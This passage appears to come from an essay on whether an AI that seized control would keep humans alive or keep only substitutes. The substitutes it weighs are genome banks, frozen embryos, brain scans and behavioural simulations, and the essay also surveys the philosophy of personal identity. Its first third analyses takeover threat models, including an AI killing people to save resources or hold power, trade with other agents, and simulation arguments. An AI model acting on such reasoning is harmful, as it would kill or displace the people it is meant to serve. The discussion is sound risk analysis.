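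Proportional caring might not save people either. The AI might care just as slightly about so many other things that providing for them all would take more resources than it is willing to use. It might also choose the best use for each block of matter separately, in which case preserving people could be a close second every time and never be chosen. Or a slight preference might not last through a long plan. If an AI has a one-in-ten chance of picking the option that preserves people, and a plan requires six such choices in a row, it has a one-in-a-million chance of completing the plan.

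### What a slight preference would buy

Even if the AI sets aside a billionth of its resources for humans, it still has to decide how to use that share, and it may prefer something other than supporting living humans as they are now.

Soares made this point to Christiano using Christiano's own example. People who set out to preserve the environment might well make deep changes to it, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI with a similar attitude to humans would produce a facsimile of humanity altered to suit its own taste. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument by imagining an AI with a slight wish, among millions of others, for free people to get what they want. They list ways of satisfying that wish that would go badly. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might keep people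 apart for their safety and let all but the most careful ruin themselves with their own wishes, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals.

One of Greenblatt's readers gave a more everyday example, a plush toy satisfying a wish for a pet. The reader thought many human desires work like this, so something fake that takes even fewer resources might satisfy an AI's desire for humans, or even for uploads.

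Christiano answered, in another exchange with Soares, that ordinary kindness includes checking with whoever receives it. Most people try something else if the creatures they want to help hate the proposed help. He thought that an AI giving a trillionth of its resources to humans might keep only stored brain-states, but that if it gave a billionth, people wouldn't even have to die. Soares doubted that an AI would acquire this kind of caring, though the exchange moved him somewhat from expecting an AI to kill people towards expecting it to keep people and warp them.

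This objection weakens the hopeful view more than the one about galaxies does. An AI willing to spend resources on keeping humans alive could also spend them on emulations, edited humans, or an enormous archive. Because sparing people takes few resources, the AI is more likely to do something for humanity, but that doesn't lead it to choose living people unless it specifically cares about them.

### Is storage much cheaper than life?

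Greenblatt suggested that once AIs had secured their power, making uploads would cost somewhere between the same as keeping people physically alive and a thousand times less. A LessWrong reader thought a gap of only a thousandfold was implausible, arguing that the fair comparison was between keeping generations of humans alive indefinitely and storing uploads without running them until someone wanted to trade for them.

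The reader is clearly right about the energy needed for upkeep. A living population needs power for as long as it lasts and an archive needs almost none, so the ratio between them grows without limit. But Greenblatt answered that upkeep hardly matters. Keeping people alive would briefly delay the AI while it moved them into shelters, and uploading them would briefly delay it while it scanned them before they died. He thought the two delays were comparable, and that either would matter more than giving humans a whole star permanently, which would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources. The reader came to agree that the initial slowdown was the main question, but still thought that even a small fraction was a lot to give up when it meant so many galaxies.

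The answer works for emulations of everyone now alive, made from scans of living people, but less well for other substitutes. A genome bank needs only a few cells from each person, or from a sample of people, and collecting them need not cause any delay. An AI could freeze or chemically fix brains and scan them centuries later, while its factories kept growing. In *AI 2027*, the robots scan people who are already dead. If the survival criterion accepts any of these substitutes, the AI can meet it with almost no delay, and so avoid nearly all the delay that keeping people alive would cause.

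However, the delay may matter less than it seems to. Ord notes that a civilisation should be willing to wait a year if waiting improves its chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. If an AI paused for its own reasons, such as testing its spacecraft, it could move people into shelters during that time without losing anything.

### Copies kept for sale

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still keep them to sell to aliens or other AIs that do. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his hope for slight concern for humans to such trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences.

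Some of the proposed trades are acausal, meaning that two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict how the other reasons. In other proposals, an AI that has just taken over might suspect that it is in a simulation, where more powerful beings test AIs and reward them for sparing their makers. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and notes that Soares has argued against relying on any such scheme.

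Trade may not lead an AI to keep people alive, and the reader who had questioned the thousandfold figure argued that it favours storage. When the AI decides, it doesn't know who the buyers are, or whether there are any, and stored copies suit the widest range of customers. Some might want humans to flourish, while others might want specimens to study, and might prefer a clean copy from the 21st century to a population that had spent millions of years in a shelter. If a customer wanted living people in a solar system, the AI could rebuild both from its records. It would lose only the customers who required the original people to have stayed alive throughout, which the reader thought was an oddly specific thing to want. The AI can also sell the same scan many times, unlike a living person.

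In symbols, let p be the chance that a suitable buyer ever appears. Let A be what that buyer would pay for people who had stayed alive throughout, and B what the buyer would pay for people restored from storage. Trade gives the AI a reason to keep people alive only if

p × (A − B) > the extra cost of keeping them alive.

If buyers don't care about the difference, A equals B and the left side is zero, however much they value humans.

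Greenblatt expected A to be well above B. He thought most of the willingness to pay would come from beings who wanted to satisfy people's actual preferences, and he would have been surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people regard as nearly as bad as death. He thought a buyer who cared about those preferences would naturally set the condition "don't upload people without their consent", because meeting it costs so little extra. The reader replied that aliens might respect human wishes about as much as humans respect the wishes of trees.

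Another reader pointed out that an AI could keep stored emulations paused until a buyer appeared, which might never happen. Greenblatt agreed that people left paused forever would count as dead, but thought that running some of them would take so few resources that any motive would be enough. That is reasonable if the AI has a motive of its own for running them, but an AI that only wanted to sell the emulations would have no reason to run them before the sale.

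### From prices to deaths

Greenblatt's estimate that about half of all people would die in a takeover comes from several separate guesses. He starts from his 85% chance of a small motive to keep people alive, and supposes that such a motive would fail to be enough about 20% of the time. That gives

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.70,

a 70% chance that a small motive is present and sufficient. He adds perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, and some chance that the AI doesn't want rapid expansion at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

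People might also die because the AI positively wanted to kill them or change them beyond recognition, to which he gives a 4% chance of extinction. Killing people might help the AI to win or hold power, which he thinks carries a further 5% chance. Together these come close to his overall figure of 25% for extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

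0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

He later became less hopeful. He gave about a 35% chance that the AI would intrinsically care enough to spend one part in 10 billion on keeping humans alive. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, to perhaps 35%.

Only the deaths from industrial expansion depend much on how many resources it takes to keep people alive. An AI that kills to win a war isn't doing it to save resources, so it would kill even if keeping people alive took fewer of them. Several readers thought Greenblatt underrated this danger, since an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have good reason to fear a counter-attack.

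### When the saving is worth having

Early in an AI's rise, its resources are small and speed matters a lot. Soares recalls, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. At that rate, burning the whole biosphere would yield less than half a millisecond of the Sun's output. That energy would be useless to an AI with a Dyson shell, but it might speed up an AI with only a few factories. *But why would the AI kill us?* also argues that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking people apart looks easier than guarding against them. A commenter replied that an AI could post several superintelligent guards for every human without using many resources compared with feeding that human. This would be true later on, but not for an AI still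 struggling to take over.

An early AI might also lack the means to scan billions of brains. If its survival criterion accepted genomes or frozen tissue, those would be the obvious substitutes, although they would preserve less of each person than a brain scan.

Even an AI that is already secure can have reason to hurry. Greenblatt's argument fails if a month's delay loses the AI much more than one part in a million of what it values. A discount rate of only 0.0012% a year makes the loss one part in a million, and economists commonly use rates of a few per cent. At 10% a year, a month's delay loses the AI almost 1% of what it values, about 500 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt adds that an AI this impatient would also have less to gain from a takeover and would be more willing to make deals with people.

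Competition between AIs also discourages them from protecting people. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that falls behind a rival may lose nearly everything, even though the total resources in the universe stay the same. If two rivals each double their industry every month, the one that stops for a month to build shelters ends up half the size of the other. An agreement to pause together would solve the problem, if they could reach one and trust it. Soares doubts that such contests would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

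The incentive to let people die is weakest for an AI that is patient and has no rivals. If it also cares about shares of its resources rather than absolute amounts, any weight above one part in 60 billion on people staying alive would outweigh a month's delay. But that weight is zero if a genome bank satisfies the survival criterion and nothing else in the AI's goals favours living people. Even a patient AI with 20 billion galaxies in reach would then gain a quarter of a galaxy by letting people die.

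## What could be rebuilt from a genome, a brain scan or a simulation

Storing genomes would let an AI avoid the delay of keeping people alive, but a genome bank is only a backup if somebody could turn it back into people. The record has to hold enough information, and whoever uses it has to supply everything it leaves out. Lost information is the worse problem, because an AI with centuries to work might invent the machines it needs but couldn't recover memories that were never recorded.

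### What a genome leaves out

A genome does nothing outside a cell. In ordinary reproduction, the egg supplies the machinery that reads the DNA, the mitochondria that power the cell, and the molecules that control the first few divisions before the embryo's own genes switch on. The womb then supplies oxygen, food and hormones for about nine months. The genome includes the genes for making eggs and wombs, but only a living body can use those genes to make them.

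If the genome exists only as data, someone has to build the DNA from it. In 2025 an international project finished building synthetic versions of yeast's chromosomes, which have about 12 million letters between them. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion, some 250 times as many, and a normal cell has two copies. The builder would then have to wrap the DNA around the right proteins and add the chemical marks that help control which genes a cell uses. Frozen cells already contain the DNA, proteins and marks, so they are a much better backup than a data file.

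### Animals brought back from frozen cells

Conservationists have already turned frozen cells into healthy, fertile animals. By the late 1970s people believed the black-footed ferret, a North American predator, was extinct, but a small population turned up in Wyoming in 1981. Until 2024, every ferret in the breeding programme descended from seven founders. Another ferret, Willa, died in 1988 with no descendants, according to the conservation group Revive & Restore, and the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance kept some of her tissue in its Frozen Zoo.

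According to ZME Science, researchers cloned Willa by replacing the genetic material in domestic ferrets' eggs with hers. They started the eggs developing with an artificial stimulus, which can be an electric shock or a chemical, and transferred the embryos to a domestic ferret, which gave birth. The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in 2020 but couldn't breed because of a disorder of the womb. Antonia and Noreen were born in 2023, and Antonia raised two kits in 2024. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins* (2025), Willa's line produced another twelve kits in the summer of 2025, six of each sex. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen have since died.

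Willa's tissue was valuable because it held genetic variation that the living ferrets had lost. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024), it had three times their genetic diversity. A human genome bank with a sample from everyone would not lack variation. But an AI that stores as little as its survival criterion allows might keep only a handful of genomes, and a population regrown from those would start out at least as inbred as the ferrets.

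The same method has gone less well with an extinct animal. Scientists put DNA from frozen cells of one of the last bucardos, a type of wild goat, into the eggs of ordinary goats. The resulting kid died within minutes of birth. Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started* notes that some people count it as the first de-extinct animal.

For most extinct species no intact cells exist, so researchers have to work from fragments of old DNA. Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, did this to make the animals it introduced in 2025 as dire wolves, a species that disappeared about 11,500 years ago. Its scientists read dire wolf DNA from ancient remains, compared it with the grey wolf's, and edited living grey wolf cells to match it in a few places. They put the edited nuclei into dog eggs whose own nuclei had been removed, then transferred dozens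 of embryos to surrogate dogs, which gave birth to three pups.

Colossal made 20 edits at 14 places in the grey wolf genome, and only 15 of the edits copy sequences found in dire wolves. The grey wolf and dire wolf genomes differ by about 12 million letters, so the pups have roughly one in every 800,000 of those differences. "It's a dog with 20 edits," said Tom Gilbert, a geneticist who advises Colossal. A group of canid specialists also rejected the company's label, though Colossal stands by it. On 1 December 2026 the company announced two more pups, bringing the total to five. IBTimes UK's *Dire Wolf Revival Sparks Debate* (2026) describes the two as cloned grey wolves with selected genetic variants.

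Colossal's larger project shows how far such estimates can slip. The company planned to have a woolly mammoth born to an elephant by 2028. It now expects one in the early 2030s, and the number of genes it thinks it must edit has risen from about 60 to about 150 (Kluger, 2026, *The Woolly Mammoth’s Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected*).

Restoring humans would be easier in one respect, because the complete human sequence is known and nobody would have to guess which differences matter. But if an AI kept only the data, the closest living relatives whose cells it could edit would be chimpanzees and bonobos. The human and chimpanzee genomes have about 35 million single-letter differences, and the two species have different numbers of chromosomes. Building the human DNA from scratch would probably make more sense than editing.

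### Embryos without anyone to carry them

A frozen embryo needs no donor egg or cloning. In July 2025 a woman in Ohio gave birth to a boy from an embryo that had spent 11,148 days in storage, about 30 and a half years. Newsday (2025) reports that this is believed to be a record. The embryo was one of three that another woman had frozen in 1994. Two survived to be implanted and one developed, according to Semafor's *World’s ‘oldest baby’ is born from 30-year-old embryo* (2025). In September 2026, ABC News' *After tragedy, a couple welcomes a daughter born from an embryo frozen* (2026) reported a birth in Greece after 22 years of storage. One baby from three embryos is too small a sample to give a success rate, but a bank would need more embryos than people it might have to restore.

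In both cases a woman carried the pregnancy. If no women were left, an artificial womb would have to carry it instead, and existing devices do only a small part of that. They keep a fetus in fluid and pass its blood through an oxygenator, so that its lungs don't have to breathe air yet. *Artificial Womb Technology* (Bashier, Balhamar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies in which fetal sheep, goats or pigs were supported this way for at least a day. The longest run was 28 days, in a lamb experiment published in 2017, and most systems that use a mechanical pump ran for a week or less. The review found no human trials.

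Some developers of artificial wombs think the first human patients are getting closer. *The EXTra-uterine Environment for Neonatal Development (EXTEND)* (Wawrla-Zepf and Flake, 2026) describes lambs whose organs grew normally for up to four weeks, starting at a stage equivalent to 22–24 weeks of human pregnancy. But Matt Kemp, who leads an Australian project, told reporters that clinical use was at least 10 to 15 years away. He hopes to give premature babies perhaps another three or four weeks in womb-like conditions (Xinhua, *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies*, 2026).

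Even a perfect version of these devices would take over only at about 22 weeks of pregnancy. That is about 20 weeks after fertilisation, because doctors count pregnancy from about two weeks before fertilisation. In 2016, two teams kept human embryos alive in a dish for up to 13 days after fertilisation. Nobody has a substitute for the womb during the roughly 18 weeks in between, when most of the organs form.

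Researchers have gone further into that middle stretch of pregnancy with mice. A group at the Weizmann Institute of Science grew mouse embryos outside the uterus until day 11 of a pregnancy that lasts about 20 days. Other researchers grew embryo-like structures from mouse stem cells, without egg or sperm, for 8.5 days. That was long enough for a beating heart to form, though Scientific American noted that only a tiny fraction of the cells got that far. None of these experiments produced a live mouse.

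Wu, a scientist, told NPR reporter Stein (2025) that development entirely outside the uterus was "a science fiction". Iltis, a critic, replied that scientists have a long history of giving such assurances and then announcing a breakthrough. Iltis's view seems the safer one to apply to an AI that had taken over the world. Nothing known in biology rules out a complete artificial womb, and forecasts based on the pace of a few human laboratories are weak evidence of what a far more capable system could build.

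### If nobody is left to help

A living ferret, goat, dog or woman carried each of the animals and babies described above to birth. With 2026 technology, a genome bank would therefore restore nobody in a world without people. The apes that might serve as surrogates are smaller than women, and no ape has ever carried a human pregnancy.

The bank would become a restorable backup once a complete artificial womb worked. An AI could wait until then, and show that the womb worked by bringing a child to term while people were still alive to look after the child. Or it could let everyone die first, expecting to solve the problem later. An unexpected obstacle would then make the extinction permanent. If the bank's existence alone satisfied the criterion for human survival, that criterion would give the AI no reason to wait.

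Children grown from stored cells would also need gut bacteria and an upbringing. Babies normally get much of their gut bacteria from their mothers, and a store of human cells doesn't include any. This is fairly easy to fix, because bacteria can survive freezing too, but they would have to be stored as well. Upbringing is harder to provide. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2000, researchers studied 136 young children living in Romanian orphanages and moved a randomly chosen half to foster families. The children who stayed behind had food and shelter, but they had lower average IQs and more trouble forming attachments than those who were fostered.

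A machine that spoke every major language and never ran out of patience might raise children much better than an understaffed orphanage does, but nobody knows, because nobody has raised children without any human contact. If it worked, the children could learn from whatever books and recordings the AI had kept, but not the habits and skills that people pass on only by doing them together. They would also have no memories except their own, just as Antonia, a ferret cloned from Willa, knows nothing that Willa learned.

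### What a brain scan records

Genomes don't contain a person's memories, which is the reason to keep brain scans as well. The most detailed scans today are connectomes, which map the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses that connect them. To make one, researchers fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph every slice with an electron microscope, and use software to follow each neuron from one slice to the next.

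In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues at Harvard and Google published the best-known human example, a map of about a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The sample contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and its data take up 1.4 petabytes.

A connectome records which neurons connect, where, and through how many synapses. It also records the size of each synapse, which roughly indicates how strongly one neuron affects the next. It doesn't show what the brain was doing at the time, and it leaves out most of the molecular detail, such as which receptors and ion channels each part of a cell contains. These affect both the strength of a synapse and how readily a neuron fires, so anyone who wanted to simulate the brain would have to estimate them from general knowledge about each type of cell.

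That approach has had some success in the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a computer model in which every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used each neuron's likely chemical transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited its neighbours. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube.

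*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) acknowledges that the fly model partly reproduced real feeding behaviour, but points out that feeding is an instinct, which any healthy fly has. The model therefore shows that wiring preserves something about flies in general, but leaves open whether it preserves what a particular fly had learned. A backup of a person would need to preserve what that person had learned.

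Results for the roundworm *C. elegans* are less encouraging. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 300 or so neurons since 1986, but nobody has produced a convincing emulation of the worm. One reason is that the map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or, in some cases, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron.

Recording a brain's activity before mapping it should help fill such gaps. The MICrONS project, which published results in 2025, recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, with more than 500 million synapses. This is the best data so far on how wiring relates to activity, but it covers only a small part of one mouse's brain. By late 2026 nobody had emulated a whole mouse brain.

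Progress may be slow partly because so few people work on brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. An AI could put far more effort into it. Their technical report deliberately does not address whether an emulation would be conscious or keep anyone's personality.

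A brain scan would need a good enough model of how neurons work, a computer to run it on, and a real or virtual body so the mind could sense and act. An AI could supply all of these in a world without people. Unlike a genome, a scan wouldn't need an egg, a womb or a surrogate. But reviving a mind from a scan has never worked, even for a worm, whereas people have been born from frozen embryos for decades.

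### Whether a still brain keeps its memories

A scan records a brain at rest, so it could preserve a person's memories only if those memories survive when all activity stops. Fairly good evidence suggests that long-term memories do. In some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their memories and personalities more or less intact. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, cites this and similar cases but warns that short-term memories are probably lost.

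Researchers taught *C. elegans* worms a behaviour, froze and revived them, and found that they still showed it. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by one of the experimenters, notes that nobody has independently repeated this work. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 300 million times as many as the worm, and nobody can yet freeze a whole human brain and revive it.

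Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors asked neuroscientists for their opinions in 2024. They received 312 responses, 33 from researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 from people listed in the programme of a computational neuroscience conference. About 12% of the first group replied to the invitation and 7% of the second. The respondents had to imagine a laboratory animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions, first with chemicals that lock its molecules in place and then by cooling. They gave these median probabilities:

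| Claim about the preserved brain | Median |
|---|---|
| It holds enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| Someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
| The same, if researchers had also recorded the animal's brain cells while it was alive | 62% |

The answers behind the 41% median had one peak near 75% and another near 10%, so the median represents neither group well. The memory specialists gave a lower median than the others, 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. Respondents agreed more on a general point, with 70.5% saying they thought long-term memory lies mainly in the pattern and strength of connections, not in finer molecular detail. But they reached no consensus on which features a scan would have to capture. Some wrote that their answers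 were "wild speculation".

In *AI 2027*, robots scan people who are already dead, so the lower odds of 40% apply. For the higher odds of 62%, the AI would have to record people's brain activity while they were alive, in far more detail than any existing method allows.

Respondents also guessed when the first emulation of each species would exist. Their median dates were 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, with a one-in-ten chance of a human emulation by 2075. These guesses predate the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, so the dates may well be too late. For an archive, though, the date matters much less than whether the information is there, because a brain can stay in storage until emulation is possible.

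Doctors were more doubtful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025, 150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties. They described a patient whose brain had been preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with tests showing it intact down to the synapses. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that "a significant amount of the neurally-encoded information" survived, such that "it may be technologically possible to revive this patient". They were not estimating the chance that the patient would ever wake. When asked a simpler question, whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 47% found the idea implausible and 28% found it plausible.

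Both surveys measure only opinion, and most physicians have no special knowledge of how brains store memories. The authors also have a stake in the results. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and "biostasis" is another word for this kind of preservation. Both surveys also assumed nearly perfect conditions. After a sudden attack with biological weapons, many brains would go without blood flow for hours or days before a robot reached them, and their cells and synapses would break down during that time. Even if the neuroscientists are right about ideal preservation, the odds for those people would be much lower.

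### Imitations built from what people say

A behavioural simulation needs no tissue at all. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would. The participants filled in a long social survey and repeated it two weeks later, so that the researchers could see how consistent people were with themselves. The simulated answers matched a person's answers 69% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time:

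69% ÷ 81% ≈ 0.85.

This is the source of the often-repeated claim that the agents are 85% accurate. But agents that knew only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored about 0.71 on the same scale. Most of the score therefore came from knowing how similar people tend to answer, and the two-hour interview added about 0.14. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, the score fell only to 0.79.

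A larger test in 2025 had weaker results. Peng, Toubia and colleagues at Columbia built "digital twins" of people who had already answered hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2 on average, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data improved predictions of how people ranked relative to one another, but did little to improve predictions of each person's exact answers.

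Both results can be true because they use different measures. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, an agent that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time without being able to tell one person from another. Always giving the same answer wouldn't produce a positive correlation with people's answers. All these agents ran on models that are now at least a year old, and newer models may do better on both measures.

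Better scores still wouldn't show that a person had been preserved. A matching answer counts as evidence for that only if an imitation would have been less likely to give it. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(match if the person is preserved) ÷ P(match if it is an imitation).

With the figures from Park and colleagues, this ratio is about 0.81 ÷ 0.69, or 1.2, for each matching answer. A long enough questionnaire could still distinguish today's agents from the person, because too few of their answers would match. But once an agent matched 81% of the time, the ratio would be 1, and more questions of this kind would not help. The agent could reach that point by getting better at guessing how people in general answer, without gaining any memories from the person.

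An interview transcript averages about 6,500 words, or roughly 40 kilobytes. Even the sparse wiring diagram priced earlier takes a petabyte per person, 25 billion times as much. Much of the wiring may have nothing to do with memory, but it seems very unlikely that so short a transcript holds most of what someone knows. If a simulated woman is asked about the kitchen she grew up in, and the interview never covered it, the language model will produce a plausible description that may be wrong.

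A better test, and one fairer to emulations, would use facts that the person knew and the simulation's makers did not. If an emulation built only from a mouse's brain tissue ran a maze that the mouse had learned, that would be strong evidence of a preserved memory, because nobody had given the model the route. Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors propose similar tests for animals. Testing this for someone who has died would require a sealed record of their private memories to check against, and few people leave one.

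So the only substitute that an AI could run today without living humans brings back the least. The table compares it with the others, and "shown" refers to results by late 2026. Whether a restored person or species is the same one as before is a separate, philosophical question.

| Substitute | What returns | What is lost | What restoration depends on | Shown in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence | New people with recorded genes | All memories, and any culture that nobody recorded | Rebuilding the DNA, then an egg, a womb and carers | Neither |
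| Frozen cells | Genetic copies of the donors | As above | An egg, a womb and carers | Animals, with living surrogates |
| Frozen embryos | New people | As above | A womb and carers | Humans, with living mothers |
| Brain scan | Perhaps one person's long-term memories and personality | The body, short-term memory, and whatever the scan missed | Enough detail in the scan, a working model of neurons, a computer, and a real or virtual body | Neither, though a fly model partly reproduces feeding |
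| Behavioural simulation | Some of a person's likely answers | Nearly everything the person never said or wrote down | Records of the person and a language model | Humans, for answers to surveys and experiments |

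## Whether a person survives as a stored or restored copy

Suppose an AI scans the brain of a woman called Anna, destroying it in the process, and keeps the file. Later it might use the file to run an emulation of her, or to build her a new brain and body. It might do this once, twice, or never. Suppose too that the scan missed nothing, to set aside technical doubts about restoration.

It is still unclear whether Anna is alive while only the file exists, and whether a person later restored from it would be Anna or a new person with her memories. Philosophers have written far more about the restored person than about the file. Their answers also matter for the file, because it can hardly keep Anna alive if the person restored from it is someone else.

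### The traveller and his replica

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, extracts from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by teletransporter. When he presses a button, a scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where a machine builds a replica out of new matter. The replica wakes up remembering Parfit's life, with the same shaving cut on his lip. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies when he presses the button and the man on Mars is someone else.

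Parfit then changes the story, in what he calls the Branch-Line Case. A new scanner leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart, so he will die within days. Over an intercom he talks to his replica, who promises to care for his wife and children and finish his book. The two men seem clearly to be different people, since when one pinches himself, the other feels nothing. Yet the machine on Mars made the replica in the same way as before. If the replica is someone else while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make them the same person.

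If an AI killed someone who had an up-to-date backup, that person would be in the same position as the man with the damaged heart. Parfit argues that this man's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would think them terrible.

His argument builds on the view that a person's survival consists in psychological continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* reports that most philosophers writing on the subject since the early 20th century have held some version of this view. A later person is psychologically connected with Anna if her mental states exist largely because of Anna's, as a memory exists because of the experience. She is psychologically continuous with Anna if a chain of such connections links them. The chain is needed because people forget. An old woman may remember her career as a lawyer but not the library fine she paid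 as a student. As a lawyer, she still remembered the fine. She is the same person as the student, and the lawyer's memories connect them.

The woman restored from Anna's file is continuous with her, but that continuity has an unusual cause, and philosophers disagree about whether the cause matters. If a person can survive only through the continuity of a working brain, Anna died during the scan and nothing can bring her back. If any reliable cause of continuity is enough, the restored woman may be Anna.

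### Restoring the same person twice

If the AI restores Anna twice, both women are psychologically continuous with her. They can't both be her, because they are two people and she was one. The usual solution is to add a no-branching condition:

a later person is Anna if and only if she is psychologically continuous with Anna and nobody else at that time is.

Under this condition, Anna survives one restoration but not two. Parfit shows how strange this is with a case in which scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, build a second replica from the same record, and the traveller on Mars ceases to exist when that replica wakes. Similarly, the AI might restore Anna, let her live for ten years, and then run her file again near another star. At that moment Anna would cease to exist and a new person would begin in her body, though nobody around her would notice any change. An AI that used this condition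 to decide who was alive could claim to protect Anna's life by deleting her spare file. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, argues that earlier wordings of the condition are inadequate and develops a new one.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that whether a later person is the same as an earlier one should depend only on how the two are related, not on what happens elsewhere. He also thought that something as important as survival shouldn't depend on a trivial fact. Parfit replied that no plausible criterion of identity can meet both demands, and concluded that identity is not what people should care about.

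Parfit supports this with a thought experiment in which surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a different body. People have survived with half a brain, so the patient would survive if only one transplant worked. If both work, his relation to each resulting person still contains everything it would have contained if the other transplant had failed, and the only difference is that there are two such people. Parfit compares someone who fears dividing as much as death to someone who is told that a drug will double his remaining years and thinks that taking it would kill him. In the patient's case, the extra years run at the same time. Parfit likens asking which of the two people is the patient to asking whether the French Socialist Party survived its split in 1881, because in both cases we can know what happened without answering the question.

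Parfit's view may be the most convenient of these for an AI trying to replace people, because it holds that a good copy is worth roughly as much to the original as her own future. But it requires a future person who is continuous with Anna, so a file that nobody runs is of no value to her. Parfit's traveller also takes some comfort from what the replica will do for his family. That comfort would be gone if an AI had stored everyone, because the replica would have no family to return to.

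Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person survives as whatever later thing follows on from her most closely, which he called her closest continuer. His proposal leaves open how to weigh memories against a continuing body. If the AI restores Anna once, the restored woman has no rival and can be Anna. If it makes two equally good copies, neither is the closest, so Anna ceases to exist. If one copy is slightly worse, Anna is the better one. *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* finds neither of the last two outcomes attractive, since both let apparently irrelevant facts decide whether a person survives.

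David Lewis avoided the tie by holding that two people were there from the start, sharing one body and the same thoughts, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view both survive, but the number of people who shared Anna's body depends on how many times an AI runs her file centuries later.

### If people are animals

Animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism, doesn't allow that a person could leave her body, as at least some versions of the earlier views do. The philosopher Eric Olson, who defends animalism, points out that people who hope to move into computers rely on the widely held assumption that identity consists in psychological continuity. An organism doesn't need psychological continuity to survive, since an embryo has no mental life. Anna's organism died when the AI destroyed her brain. A body built from her file would be a new organism, and an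 emulation wouldn't be an organism, so on this view Anna would still be dead after any restoration.

One argument for animalism is that wherever a person sits, a human animal sits too, and the animal seems to be thinking. If the person isn't the animal, there are two thinkers in the same place. Another argument is that people take an ultrasound picture of a 12-week-old foetus to show someone who will one day be an adult, although no adult is psychologically continuous with a foetus.

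The main objection to animalism concerns brain transplants. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira 2025), a student thesis that argues for survival by uploading, describes a patient dying after a car crash. A computer could run the patient's mind and control a new body, or the patient's brain could be transplanted into a new body. Many people would say that a successful transplant saves the patient. Animalists would say that neither option does, because they think the patient is the animal left behind with an empty head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animalists generally admit that this counts against their view, but think other considerations outweigh it.

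A copy might still be worth something to Anna even if it isn't her. Olson's *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) questions whether transferring information could move a human being into a computer, then asks whether the procedure might serve people's interests just as well even if it couldn't. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes a type from its tokens, such as a novel from its printed copies. He argues that uploading destroys the token but saves the type, and that a person may have good reason to accept that. This would be a reason for someone to choose uploading, but Anna didn't choose it.

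The restored woman would sincerely say she was Anna whether or not she was, so asking her wouldn't settle any of this. A machine could copy a sleeping person so exactly that, when the original and the duplicate woke in identical boxes, both would be convinced they were the original and neither could work out which they were.

### All at once, or one neuron at a time

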